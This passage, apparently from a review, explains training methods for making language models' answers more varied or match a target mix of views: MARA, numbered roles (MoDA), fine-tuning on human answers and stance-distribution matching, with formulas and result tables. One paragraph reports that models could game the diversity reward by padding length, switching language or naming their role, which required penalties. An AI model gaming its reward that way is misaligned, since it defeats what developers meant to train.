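MARA makes all good answers equally likely. It takes a good answer that the reference model gives often as an anchor, and adds a bonus to the reward of each rarer good answer to offset its rarity. If a correct method is 15 times rarer than the anchor, the bonus is β · log 15, or about 0.27 at β = 0.1. Where there are no good answers, the model stays close to the reference model. The researchers report more variety with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

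Taken literally, this target could favour longer answers. It gives every good text the same probability, and there are far more ways to write a good long answer than a good short one. A longer text is also usually less probable as a whole, so it would receive a larger bonus. Developers who use the method would do well to monitor length, among other features.

When Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by its outcome's probability and use no KL penalty, the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. An outcome with half the reward of the best one would still appear half as often as the best one, which is acceptable for jokes but not for doses of a medicine. A KL penalty then only has to keep the model near its starting point, not prevent collapse.

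### Variety on request

Not every question needs a varied answer. Someone who asks for Einstein's birthday wants one date. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method, MoDA, that makes variety depend on a line in the system prompt. During training, the model answers each request six times, under the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no description, and the model learns to answer differently under each. Part of the reward for answer i is its distance from the most similar of the other five,

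d_i = min over j ≠ i of (1 − e_i·e_j)/2

where e_i is the answer's embedding, scaled to length 1. An answer earns this part only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on five answers from the original model. Without the numbered role, the model is supposed to behave as it did before.

Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original about 18. The table shows broader results for Qwen3-8B, with step-by-step reasoning off and on. The mathematics and general rows come from tests that gave the model no role.

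| Measure | Reasoning off: before | Reasoning off: after | Reasoning on: before | Reasoning on: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety (four open-ended tests) | 0.164 | 0.419 | 0.174 | 0.695 |
| Quality on NoveltyBench, one of the four | 4.58 | 5.47 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.5% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 83.9% |
| Average of seven general tests | 62.9% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

With reasoning off, the method seems to have almost no drawbacks. With reasoning on, variety quadrupled, but quality on NoveltyBench fell by almost a third. Mathematics scores also fell by more than six points even though the prompt contained no role, so leaving out the role doesn't fully restore the original behaviour. This is because training changed the weights that all the roles share.

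Models could also exploit the reward for being different, so the researchers had to add penalties for long answers, switching to another language and mentioning the role number. When they rewarded only difference, without checking quality, performance under the roles collapsed.

One of the published examples suggests that new habits can emerge even with these safeguards. The researchers asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. Under the six roles, the trained model named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. Four of these titles contain "night" or "midnight", and several are less obvious choices for a list of top books than the original answer. Five of the trained model's answers also split their reasons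 into labelled points, whereas the original model's answers were short paragraphs. This is only one example, but it would be a good starting point for the kind of test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

### Specifying the mix of answers

The remaining approaches let developers say how often each kind of answer should appear. One is to supply examples. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on human survey responses and human programs, and variety moved towards the human level whether a model had started with too little or too much. With enough survey data, all four came close to that level on all three surveys. They also prove a limit on the remaining error:

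|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

C is the average similarity of two independent answers, p is the distribution of human answers, and q is the distribution of the model's answers. If fine-tuning reduces the divergence between p and q to 0.04, the average similarity of the model's answers can differ from that of human answers by at most 0.2. This remedy requires many human answers to similar questions, which exist for opinion surveys and programming exercises but not for most of what people ask.

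Dierking and colleagues let the developer write down the mix directly. In stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses a dimension of disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and a target distribution of views along it. During training, one judge model decides which prompts raise the issue and another rates the stance of each answer. A second penalty, with weight ν, grows as the mix of stances departs from the target. In an idealised version with a separate target for each prompt, the share of each view s at the optimum is

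p∗(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, with a = ν/(ν + β)

Here p_RLHF(s) is the share that ordinary training would produce and q(s) is the target share. If ordinary training gives one view 98 per cent and the target is 50, setting ν equal to β reduces the share to 87.5 per cent, and setting it to nine times β reduces the share to about 60. Within each view, the relative probabilities of the answers stay as ordinary training would leave them, so the model can still learn to argue each view well. Lowering β also no longer drives the less rewarded view's share to zero.

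The practical version pools stances over all relevant prompts, since a single prompt yields too few answers for a reliable estimate. A model could therefore meet a 50–50 target by taking the individualist side in every answer about work and the collectivist side in every answer about family. Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target more natural, but a user who asks only about work would see no variety. Their evaluation is preliminary. In two settings, training concentrated a Llama 3 8B model on the rewarded side of one dimension and moved its stances on another dimension closer to the target. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability, and they suggest combining it with recognition training.

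These methods ask developers for quite different decisions.

| Method | What the developer specifies | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entropy weight (Slocum and colleagues) | One number for variety | Which answers become more varied |
| MARA (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Which answers count as good | How many wordings each idea has |
| Numbered roles (*Forty Shades of Blue*) | A quality threshold and a measure of difference | Whether the differences matter to users |
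| Fine-tuning on human answers (Skobelev and colleagues) | A sample of answers from the intended population | Requests unlike those in the sample |
| Stance-distribution matching (Dierking and colleagues) | The target mix of views and the issues it applies to | The mix on any single prompt |

In the imagined survey on income inequality, 55 per cent of people chose the most popular of four answers. A model trained with an entropy weight of 1 would give the answers in roughly the survey's proportions, as would a model fine-tuned on enough of the survey responses. A model trained with MARA would give each answer 25 per cent of the time if the developer counted all four as good and each had a single wording. With stance-distribution matching, the developer could aim for either of these distributions or any other, and would have to defend the choice.
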